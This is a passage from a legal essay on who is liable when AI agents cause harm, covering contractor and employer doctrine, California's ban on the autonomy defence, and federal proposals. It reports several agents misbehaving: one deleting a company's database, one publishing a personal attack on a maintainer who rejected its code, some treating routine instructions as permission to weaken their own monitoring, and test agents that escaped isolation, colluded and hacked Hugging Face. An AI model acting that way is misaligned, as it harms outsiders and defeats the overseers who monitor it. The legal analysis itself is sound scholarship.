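The rule on independent contractors is a much better precedent for anyone who wants an agent's autonomy to reduce their liability. A householder who hires a roofing firm is generally not liable if a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. The householder specifies the finished roof, and the firm decides how to do the work. According to the second Restatement of Torts, the job is the contractor's own enterprise, so the contractor is the right party to prevent the risk and to bear and spread its cost.

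Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm the contractor causes. To tell a contractor from an employee, courts look mainly at whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done. They also consider factors such as who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business. A company that gives an AI agent a goal and leaves the method to the agent could argue that it is in the same position as someone who hires a contractor.

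The rule has many exceptions, however. The Restatement repeats a judge's remark that the rule now matters mainly as an introduction to its exceptions. Hirers are liable for their own negligence if they choose a contractor they should have known was incompetent. They can also be liable when the work, such as demolishing a wall beside a busy pavement, is dangerous without special precautions. Some duties also stay with the hirer, whoever does the work.

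*Maloney v Rath* (1968), another decision of California's Supreme Court, is about a duty of this last kind. Rath's brakes failed and her car hit Maloney's. Rath had paid a mechanic to overhaul the brakes about three months earlier. He had done it badly, but she had no reason to suspect a problem. The court still held her liable because she could not delegate the duty to keep her brakes in working order. It reasoned that a car with bad brakes can kill people, and that the person who chooses the mechanic can insist on one who is competent and able to pay for his mistakes.

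The court refused to make drivers strictly liable for every brake failure. Rath had to pay because her mechanic had been negligent, and she could then try to recover the money from him.

Companies often hope to avoid liability by giving work to outsiders. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that they succeed less often than people think. In areas such as consumer protection and discrimination, American law requires large companies to police the outside firms they use. A bank that hires an independent call centre, for example, may have to regulate how the centre treats the bank's customers.

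### A contractor with nothing to pay

The contractor rule assumes that the contractor can pay. A householder can reasonably tell an injured passer-by to claim against a roofing firm that has insurance and charges enough to afford it. In *Becker v Interstate Properties* (1977), a young building worker had been injured by the truck of a contractor with very little insurance. A federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey courts would hold a developer liable for choosing a contractor that could not pay for the harm it caused. Most courts have not followed that decision, so a victim can be left with a claim against a contractor that cannot pay.

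A victim has even less recourse against an AI agent than against an uninsured roofer, because the agent owns nothing and the victim cannot sue it. The agent also does not run its own enterprise or set a price that covers accidents, so half of the justification for the contractor rule is missing. If the rule applied to AI agents, the loss would stay with the victim.

The other half, control, is only partly present. The user of an agent may not know which command it will run next, but decides what it can reach and can usually switch it off. A householder who took away a roofer's ladder, by contrast, would be interfering in the roofer's own business. Mukherjee and Chang worry that autonomy could protect users from liability under copyright law, where vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise the infringement. Employment law largely avoids this problem, because an employer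 who has the right to control the work is still the employer even if they never use that right. Users who could restrict an agent's permissions but don't are in much the same position.

The contractor argument is stronger when the contractor is the company that supplies the agent. Suppose a dental practice pays a software firm to run an agent that books appointments, and the firm chooses the model, sets the permissions and monitors the logs. The practice then resembles a householder who hires a contractor, and the firm can be sued. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a company's own files resembles the householder much less, because he sets each task and decides what the agent can access.

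Even the dental practice might have duties it could not pass on, such as protecting its patients' records. A supplier should be treated as the responsible contractor only if victims can recover damages from it.

### Hiring software

Several scholars have proposed treating AI as an employee so that vicarious liability applies. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares AI with products, animals, slaves, children and legal persons, but thinks a servant acting for a human principal is a better model. The AI carries out somebody else's task with some independence, and it has no money. Lior calls it a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning that a court order against it would be worthless, so the principal has to pay.

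The 2006 edition of the American Law Institute's summary of agency law takes the opposite view. It states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Lior replies that the passage calls programs instruments only "at present", and that software has changed a lot since 2006. That is true, but the passage does not help a user who argues that the program acted autonomously, because it gives a program's surprising behaviour the same legal consequences as a fault in any other tool.

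Lior uses the analogy to argue for strict liability for AI accidents, but respondeat superior doesn't go that far. If a courier has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel, he was not negligent, and his employer owes nothing to the people he hits. An employer can be liable without being at fault, but only if the employee was at fault. A rule that made companies pay for every accident involving AI would be stricter than the rule for human staff. It might still be a good rule, but employment law doesn't justify it. Lior acknowledges that some readers would find a direct call for strict liability "less fanciful".

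Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, notes that the doctrine already covers employees who use software to do wrong. American prosecutors had no trouble charging sellers of posters on Amazon who agreed to program their pricing software not to undercut each other. The doctrine fails when no employee has done anything wrong, because software cannot itself commit a civil wrong. The people who wrote the software may work for another company, and the harm may come from an unexpected combination of one firm's program, another firm's use of it and a third firm's hardware.

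Diamantis describes the death of Wanda Holbrook, a worker at an American car plant. In 2015 an assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it was not supposed to enter and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies. If an employee of one of them had dropped a part on her, he could have said that the company killed her. Because a robot killed her, he had to look for earlier negligence in its design or installation.

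A company can therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software that makes the same mistakes, which is a poor reason for the victim to receive less compensation. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis warns that some corporations are automating work to exploit this loophole. He proposes treating an algorithm as a corporation's employee if the corporation has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm did, just as it would for harm done by a person in the same job.

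This treats software and staff equally, but a court would need a way to decide when software's actions were wrongful. It could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test works well for PocketOS, because a programmer who deleted a storage volume without checking its contents would plainly have been careless. It works less well for mistakes that no human would make, or for an agent that does in a second what would take a person all day.

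*Agents Aren't Agents* raises two other objections. The first is that the law disciplines human agents by threatening their savings, careers and freedom, and these threats have no effect on an AI system. This objection is less damaging to vicarious liability, which puts most of its pressure on the employer. A company can also take away a careless AI agent's permissions, often more quickly than an employer can fire a careless driver. The second objection is that people who hear an AI called their "agent" may trust it to be loyal, although the companies behind it have given it instructions of their own. This is a good reason to avoid the word in advertising.

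Diamantis himself does not seem to consider the matter settled. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria that any such scheme should meet, including good incentives and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most available schemes fail to meet them.

### The crane driver

The most serious objection in *Agents Aren't Agents* is that nobody can tell who the employer is. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds a tool around it, and the user gives it a job. All of them influence what it does, and most profit from it. Lior argues that whoever created, owned or dispatched the AI is responsible, which leaves a court with too many candidates. She does doubt that liability belongs with people who only watch a machine, such as the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

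Courts have faced a version of this problem when one business lends a worker to another. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1946, the Mersey Docks and Harbour Board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that was loading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The board paid the driver's wages and could dismiss him, but the contract described him as the firm's servant. The judges held the board liable because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. They also held that a contract between the two businesses could not determine who was liable to the injured man.

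PocketOS was in roughly the firm's position, since it chose the job but did not help train the model that did it. On this reasoning, the developer would be responsible for how an agent does its work, whatever the terms of service say, and the user would be responsible for the task and for what was left within the agent's reach. These responsibilities can overlap. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal held that two companies could both be vicariously liable for the same worker, and there is no obvious reason why only one party should be liable for an AI agent.

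### Job applications at one in the morning

A federal court in California has already used the idea of agency against an AI supplier. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He alleged that one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

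American employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v Workday* that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, which only applies the criteria an employer gives it. According to Mobley, the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

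The software's autonomy therefore counted against Workday, which would have had a better defence if the software had mechanically followed each employer's instructions. Lin did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

The agent in this case was Workday, which has money and can appear in court, so most of the objections to treating software as an employee don't apply. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about an imaginary literary agency whose AI pitches books to publishers. It argues that if anyone is the author's agent, it is the company, which must take full responsibility for what the AI does. Such a ruling still leaves the employers responsible, as they would be if they had hired a human recruiter.

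### The agent that took rejection badly

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes how an AI agent submitted a code change on 9 February 2026 to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change because the project does not accept contributions from agents acting on their own. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name, accusing him of insecurity and of guarding his little territory.

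The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes a statement in which the operator calls the project "a kind of social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and write a blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post.

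Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that this is broadly true and the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

If the agent had been an employee, the post would almost certainly have been within the scope of its employment. Answering reviewers and blogging about the work were part of the job. The quarrel was about the work, like the one that ended with a thrown hammer, and the agent had no personal motive of the kind that spared the hospital from liability in *Lisa M.* The instruction to "act more professional" is also what a manager would tell an employee who had done the job badly.

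Vicarious liability would still require a civil wrong, and defamation is the obvious candidate. Calling someone insecure is usually a matter of opinion, which American law protects. False statements of fact can be defamatory, and Shambaugh reports that the agent's writing contained obvious ones. A private person who sues for defamation must normally show at least negligence about the truth. Software cannot be negligent, so the claim might fail under current law for the reason Diamantis gives. It would have a better chance if the court asked how a careful human blogger would have behaved.

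Shambaugh might not need to rely on vicarious liability, because the operator's own conduct was poor. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added to the file, which the agent was allowed to rewrite. This makes it less likely that the operator wanted a fight. But someone who lets a worker rewrite its own instructions and tells it not to ask questions has chosen not to know what it will do. The operator's conduct over the next six days is even harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew what the agent had done.

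None of this was much use to Shambaugh while the operator remained anonymous, because an employer can be made to pay only if the victim can identify it. Manita and Amari quote a contributor to SymPy, another project the agent had approached, who said that "no human will be held accountable" in such cases.

### Permission that nobody meant to give

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. The same misunderstanding by human employees would matter for some legal purposes but not others. An employee's authority to act depends partly on what he could reasonably believe his employer wants. A clerk who reasonably reads an instruction as permission to sign a contract can bind the company to that contract.

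An employee's act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer did not authorise it. Suppose a manager tells a night guard to do something about the false alarms, and the guard disconnects the fire alarm. If a visitor is then hurt in a fire, the employer would be liable for the guard's carelessness because he was trying to do his job. Similarly, if AI agents misread a routine instruction and the resulting weaker monitoring of them led to an outsider's injury, the company could not avoid liability by pointing to the misreading. Every user gives routine instructions, and the agents' tendency to read too much into them is as characteristic a risk of using them as drunken sailors were of running a ship.

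The company might do better under the German rule if it showed that it had supervised its agents carefully. But the monitoring is a large part of that supervision. An employer could perhaps be excused the first time a guard disconnected the alarm, if it had no reason to expect this. After that, it would have to show that it had put the switch out of his reach.

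## California's ban on the autonomy defence

Courts decide whether an animal's or employee's independence counts in favour of the owner or employer. For AI, California's legislature has made part of that decision itself. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in civil suits over harm done by AI have not been able to argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). Although the section is less than 130 words long, it is hard to say how much it changes the law.

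### What defendants can and cannot argue

The section defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The system can have a lot of autonomy or very little, so the definition covers customer service chatbots as well as agents.

The ban applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only those who had developed or used it when Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced the bill in January 2025. Legislators added "modified" by the end of April. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the final wording covers the entire supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it, even if that business knows little about how the model works.

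In the PocketOS case, the ban would apply to Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS. It would probably not apply to Railway, which only stored the data that the agent deleted. Railway could still argue that the agent's act was a superseding cause, though that argument would be weak.

Under subdivision (c), defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, which is an argument that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it. They may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The drafting is untidy because it treats evidence on causation and foreseeability as part of an affirmative defence, when showing that a harm was unforeseeable usually means disputing part of the plaintiff's case. But the legislature clearly meant to allow the evidence.

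The word "entity" is also a slightly careless choice. A defendant might argue that the AI is itself an entity and ask the jury to assign it some of the fault. A court would probably refuse, since that would restore much of the defence that the ban removes.

Suppose one of the car rental businesses sued PocketOS in a California court. The company's founder, Jer Crane, made three points in public that PocketOS might want to repeat there:

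- He wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". PocketOS could not use this as a defence.
- He wrote that the company had no idea the token could delete a database. PocketOS could still argue this, because it bears on foreseeability.
- He blamed Cursor and Railway. PocketOS could argue this too, because it bears on the fault of other companies.

The section doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. The rental business would still have to prove that PocketOS owed it a duty, was careless and caused its loss. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a campaign group that supported the bill, told senators that the bill did not make it any easier for plaintiffs to prove their case and that the group would have liked California to go further. Its letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

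Removing a defence therefore does not help a victim whose problem is that no human did anything wrong. Scott Shambaugh, for example, would still face the same obstacle to a defamation claim.

### A defence that had never succeeded

When the California legislature banned the autonomy defence, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had found no defendant who had won with it and had given one example of a defendant who had tried.

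In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because Moffatt had not applied before the flight. When Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline reportedly argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

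*Moffatt v Air Canada* is weak evidence that companies were about to blame their machines. The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's own summary of the airline's position, and he noted that the airline had not explained it. The chatbot only answered questions, so it had very little operational autonomy. The decisions of a Canadian small-claims tribunal also don't bind anyone in California.

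Defendants in American AI cases had mostly used arguments other than the autonomy defence. They had relied on the right to free speech, on the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, or on weaknesses in the plaintiff's case, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis written for the final vote. The staff called the bill "largely preemptive".

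The ban's two sponsors did not want to wait for a real case. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute compared the bill to dog-bite law, under which a negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog. It also pointed out that an AI has no insurance or bank account.

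The bill's opponents were TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce. TechNet feared that the bill would impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. In a joint letter, the two groups accepted the aim of stopping defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but worried that a court might also exclude any evidence about the AI that was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others.

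That was a reasonable worry about the bill as it then stood. Under its wording, a defendant "may not assert" that the AI autonomously caused the harm. An engineer who testifies that the software chose a route nobody had programmed comes close to asserting that, even if the testimony is meant to explain what the company could have known.

Legislators responded on 2 September 2025 by adding subdivision (c), which names the same three subjects as the joint letter. Eight days later, the Children's Advocacy Institute told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amendments had removed the opposition and that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. The Assembly had passed an earlier version by 70 votes to 1 in May. Newsom signed the bill, and *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assembly Member Krell's office, announced the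 signing on 13 October.

### The navigation software that sped up

The California Assembly's staff illustrated the bill with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., that makes AI navigation software for self-driving vehicles. XYZ advertises the software as extensively tested, but to save money it has skipped several recommended safety protocols and has not properly tested the software in construction zones. When a vehicle comes to an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data and accelerates instead of stopping. The vehicle hits and badly injures a pedestrian.

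The pedestrian has a good negligence claim. XYZ had a duty to make its product reasonably safe and breached it by skipping the tests. The crash would not have happened without the defective software, and anyone who makes navigation software should expect road closures. XYZ may argue that the vehicle's manufacturer was also at fault for not including a manual override. Before 2026, it might also have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause of the crash, but the section now bars that defence.

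Now suppose XYZ had followed every protocol and run thousands of tests on road closures without a failure, but the software still accelerated because of a rare combination of shadows and misplaced cones. XYZ still can't use the software's autonomy as a defence, but it can produce its test records and argue that it took reasonable care. If the jury agrees, the negligence claim fails, as it would have without the ban.

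The pedestrian might do better with a product liability claim, which can succeed if the software was defective even though XYZ was careful. A product that accelerates towards a closed road sounds defective, but the pedestrian would still have to prove the defect. AB 316 didn't create this kind of claim.

Even if XYZ skipped the recommended tests, it might defeat the negligence claim if its experts proved that the tests would have missed this fault, because none of them included an unmarked closure. XYZ's carelessness would then not have caused the crash. Subdivision (c) allows this evidence because it concerns causation. If the section had imposed strict liability, as TechNet feared, neither XYZ's test records nor its experts' opinion about the skipped tests would matter.

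### Unforeseeability as a way round the ban

Defendants may not argue that the AI acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The two arguments may be hard to tell apart in practice. Assembly staff seem to have thought the bill would prevent both, as they wrote in their analysis that defendants might argue an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But the same analysis lists evidence about foreseeability among the things defendants may present. The quoted sentence probably dates from before the September amendment, and courts should follow the text of the section where it conflicts with the analysis.

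Courts could respect both the ban and subdivision (c) by admitting evidence about what people could have foreseen, but not arguments that rest only on the software's autonomy. As with Matthias's robot pet, negligence depends on whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the particular act. XYZ could therefore present the accident record of similar software, or testimony that nobody in the industry knew such software might accelerate at a closure. But it should not be allowed to argue that the crash was unforeseeable simply because the software makes its own decisions. Every system the section covers works out its own outputs, so allowing this argument would in effect give every defendant the banned defence.

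One way to check is to imagine that the product was a brake. A clean record over 50,000 trials would be relevant to whether its maker should have expected it to fail, but a claim that the brake had decided to fail would not be.

Some arguments will be harder to classify. Suppose an agent causes a new kind of harm, and the developer's expert testifies that the model is too complex for anyone to list everything it might do. A court should probably admit this testimony, because it concerns what a careful developer could have known. But it may not help the developer much, since the plaintiff can argue that an agent whose behaviour nobody could fully predict should have had tighter limits.

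The section may seem merely symbolic if defendants can still bring in all the useful evidence. Baker Botts says the autonomy defence was "always legally questionable" and thinks the section makes explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway. The existing rules on superseding causes support this view.

The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that removing a defence might help plaintiffs win and encourage people to file suits they would not otherwise have filed, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). A day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time, so ten extra days would cost the state over $100,000. The Children's Advocacy Institute instead predicted earlier settlements and fewer motions and appeals. Neither offered any data, and both could be right, since people might file more suits and finish each one sooner.

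For now, the ban mostly clarifies the law. It may still affect some trials, because a plaintiff's lawyer can now ask the judge to exclude the autonomy defence, which could persuade a juror even if no judge would accept it. A company that expects to blame a rogue AI might also settle sooner once its lawyers explain that it can't use that defence.

The section could have a much larger effect if AI systems became moral agents. If an AI ever chose to do harm as freely and knowingly as Hart and Honoré's stranger with the petrol, its developer would have a serious argument that the AI's choice had broken the chain of causes, but California would bar that argument as a defence. The developer would surely try to present the same facts as evidence about causation, and a court would have to decide whether the section's ban or its allowance for such evidence prevailed. Such a case would be the hardest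 test of Krell's prediction, made when she announced the signing, that the law would hold up as the technology evolved.

No court appears to have applied the section yet, so these readings remain guesses about what judges will do.

### The Hugging Face attack

The best-known lawsuit over AI agents in California involves the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company said its AI had used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability.

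The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on behalf of the people of the state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which includes deceptive business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties. According to Boone, Bonta also wants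 OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

Bonta chose general laws that long predate AI agents. California passed an AI safety law in 2025, but according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the law did not cover this attack.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing them, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

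Bonta also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with his claim that the attack was foreseeable if break-ins were foreseeable as a kind of harm but their targets and timing were not. The unpredictability would then be part of the case against OpenAI, because it made close monitoring more important.

The June breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which OpenAI did not notice until August, partly supports the allegation about missed signs. It suggests that the company could have checked its own records and learned what its agents were capable of, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face in July.

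OpenAI's public reply did not rely on autonomy either. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

The comparison with other labs might help OpenAI show that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the agents' behaviour was a surprise, unless the labs learned only after July that agents could behave like this.

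### Whether the ban reaches the state's suit

The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention section 1714.46. The complaint did not need to cite that section, since it gives nobody a right to sue. The section would become relevant only if OpenAI argued in court that its agents had acted on their own.

Even then, the ban might not apply to the whole case. It covers suits alleging that AI caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California. That wording arguably fits the nuisance claim, because a public nuisance harms the community. It fits the unfair competition claim less well, because the attorney general can seek penalties for a deceptive practice without showing harm to the state.

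Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could proceed without the ban. He alleges that the company itself ran dangerous tests with poor monitoring and misled the public about them. Even complete autonomy on an AI agent's part would not excuse a company for making false promises about how it tests its models.

The section would fit much better if Hugging Face itself sued OpenAI in California for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. OpenAI both developed and used the models, and the harm to Hugging Face would be obvious. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that hundreds of agents had organised the attack among themselves. It could still argue that nobody had reason to expect an attack like this, or that Hugging Face had been careless with its security. But it would be harder to blame Hugging Face for leaving the vulnerability open, because the vulnerability was previously unknown.

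### Utah's earlier rule

Utah legislated on this before California. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, someone who breaks a consumer protection law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot use the defence that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act.

Utah's rule is narrower than California's because it doesn't cover ordinary negligence suits, so the pedestrian whom XYZ's software injured could not use it. But it doesn't require a plaintiff to have suffered harm, so a regulator could use it to fine a company for a chatbot's false promises. It would have applied to Air Canada's chatbot if the case had arisen in Utah.

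The Utah act also covers crime, so someone who commits an offence with the help of generative AI, or intentionally prompts it to commit one, can be guilty of that offence. This stops people from escaping guilt by blaming the AI, but it doesn't cover a user who had no idea that their instruction would lead to a crime. A Texas law that took effect on the same day as California's focuses, according to Baker Botts, on intentional misconduct rather than the resulting harm.

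### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued for trying existing law first at an event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson compared agents to tools, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

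That comparison covers only the easy case. A company that tells an agent to mislead customers is obviously responsible when it does, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports Ferguson's broader point that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. This covers the harder cases too, but he made the point in a speech, which has no legal force. An investigation might do more to settle what the FTC's powers cover, and the agency had reportedly opened one into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR by the end of September.

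Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed much more protective of developers. When the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, he dissented because he did not think a developer should answer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible because a customer who posts fake reviews chooses to misuse the tool, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly distinguished human misuse from an AI's own acts.

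### Proposals in Congress

Criminal law has a gap that neither the FTC's powers nor California's ban fills. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm explained at a Senate hearing on 30 September that such requirements fit AI agents poorly. This is the gap that Krook described. California's ban can't fill it because the ban applies only to civil suits, and removing a defence doesn't establish the intention that the statute requires.

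Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns more broadly that when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, it may turn out that "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is true of some cases but not most, since victims can still sue careless companies for negligence.

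Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap by changing what prosecutors and plaintiffs have to prove. Hawley announced the plan the day before the hearing, and the two senators had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October. The bill would amend the hacking statute to create criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

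The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, which is unusually strict for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Under this test, arguing that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face would not help OpenAI, because a developer's offence would be failing to restrain them. OpenAI could still try to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

Ohm went further at the hearing and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under her draft, XYZ would have to pay the injured pedestrian even if it had run every recommended test. In California, the company could still defeat a negligence claim by showing the jury its test results.

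## Whether blaming the AI leaves less for people

California's ban and the bills in Congress aim to stop companies from citing an AI's autonomy to reduce their own responsibility. Ferguson's complaint about "anthropomorphizing" suggests a broader worry that any blame people give to an AI reduces the blame they give to the company behind it. That would follow if responsibility for each harm were a fixed total, so that assigning 20% to an AI agent left only 80% for everyone else. Juries divide damages in roughly this way, but blame seems to work differently.

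### Two gunmen and a hardy victim

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that responsibility has no fixed total. Several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and none of them is less responsible just because the others are too. If ten people beat a man to death, each deserves far more than a tenth of the blame a lone killer would.

Alex Kaiserman, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees that the fixed total is a mistake but thinks Zimmerman missed something. He compares three cases:

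- **One Assassin:** A gunman shoots a man dead.
- **Two Assassins:** A second gunman fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the man by itself.
- **Hardy Victim:** Two gunmen again fire at the same moment, but this man is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Neither gunman knows this.

Zimmerman thinks the first gunman is equally responsible for the death in all three cases. Kaiserman agrees about the first two, because the first gunman's bullet was enough to kill and the second bullet didn't make it less deadly. But in Hardy Victim the first bullet only contributed to the death, so Kaiserman thinks the man who fired it is less responsible.

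Zimmerman objects that every shot depends on its surroundings to kill. A lone gunman's bullet kills only if there is no wall in the way and the victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. Zimmerman sees no reason it should matter that one of the things a killer relies on is another person's shot. Kaiserman replies that when we judge responsibility, we treat normal circumstances as background. Not wearing a vest is normal and a second bullet isn't, so only the second bullet counts as another cause.

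The other cause doesn't have to be a person. If the second bullet came from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf, the first gunman would have contributed as much to the death as if a second gunman had fired it, and Kaiserman thinks he would be just as responsible. His responsibility is smaller because his bullet was only part of the cause, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the rest.

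Being responsible for an outcome is also different from deserving blame for it. The first gunman in Hardy Victim fired with the same intention as the lone assassin and presumably thought his bullet would kill. Kaiserman accepts that this gunman may be just as blameworthy as the assassin.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula that gives the opposite results. They count the smallest number of changes, N, that would make the outcome depend on a person's act, and set that person's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1). In Hardy Victim, the death already depends on each shot, so N is 0 and each gunman scores 1. In Two Assassins, the death depends on one man's shot only if the other shot is removed, so N is 1 and each gunman scores 1/2.

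The formula makes responsibility too easy to dilute. Suppose 700 people each send an AI agent to attack a website that any one of the agents could bring down. The formula would give each person a responsibility score of 1/700, even though each person's agent was enough to bring the site down. Kaiserman's answer, that each person is fully responsible, is much more plausible.

### Lightning, trolleys and the PocketOS token

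Kaiserman also discusses cases in which one person's act leads to another's. A man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, but it goes out. A passer-by who hates the same person relights it, and the bomb kills the enemy. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had stayed lit, and one might say that the passer-by took over some of his responsibility.

But the bomber still seems less responsible if lightning, rather than a passer-by, relights the fuse, even though lightning can't take over anybody's responsibility. Kaiserman argues that this is because lighting the fuse was not enough, in the circumstances, to kill the victim. Hart and Honoré would stress that the passer-by acted freely and deliberately, but on Kaiserman's account that makes no difference to the bomber's responsibility.

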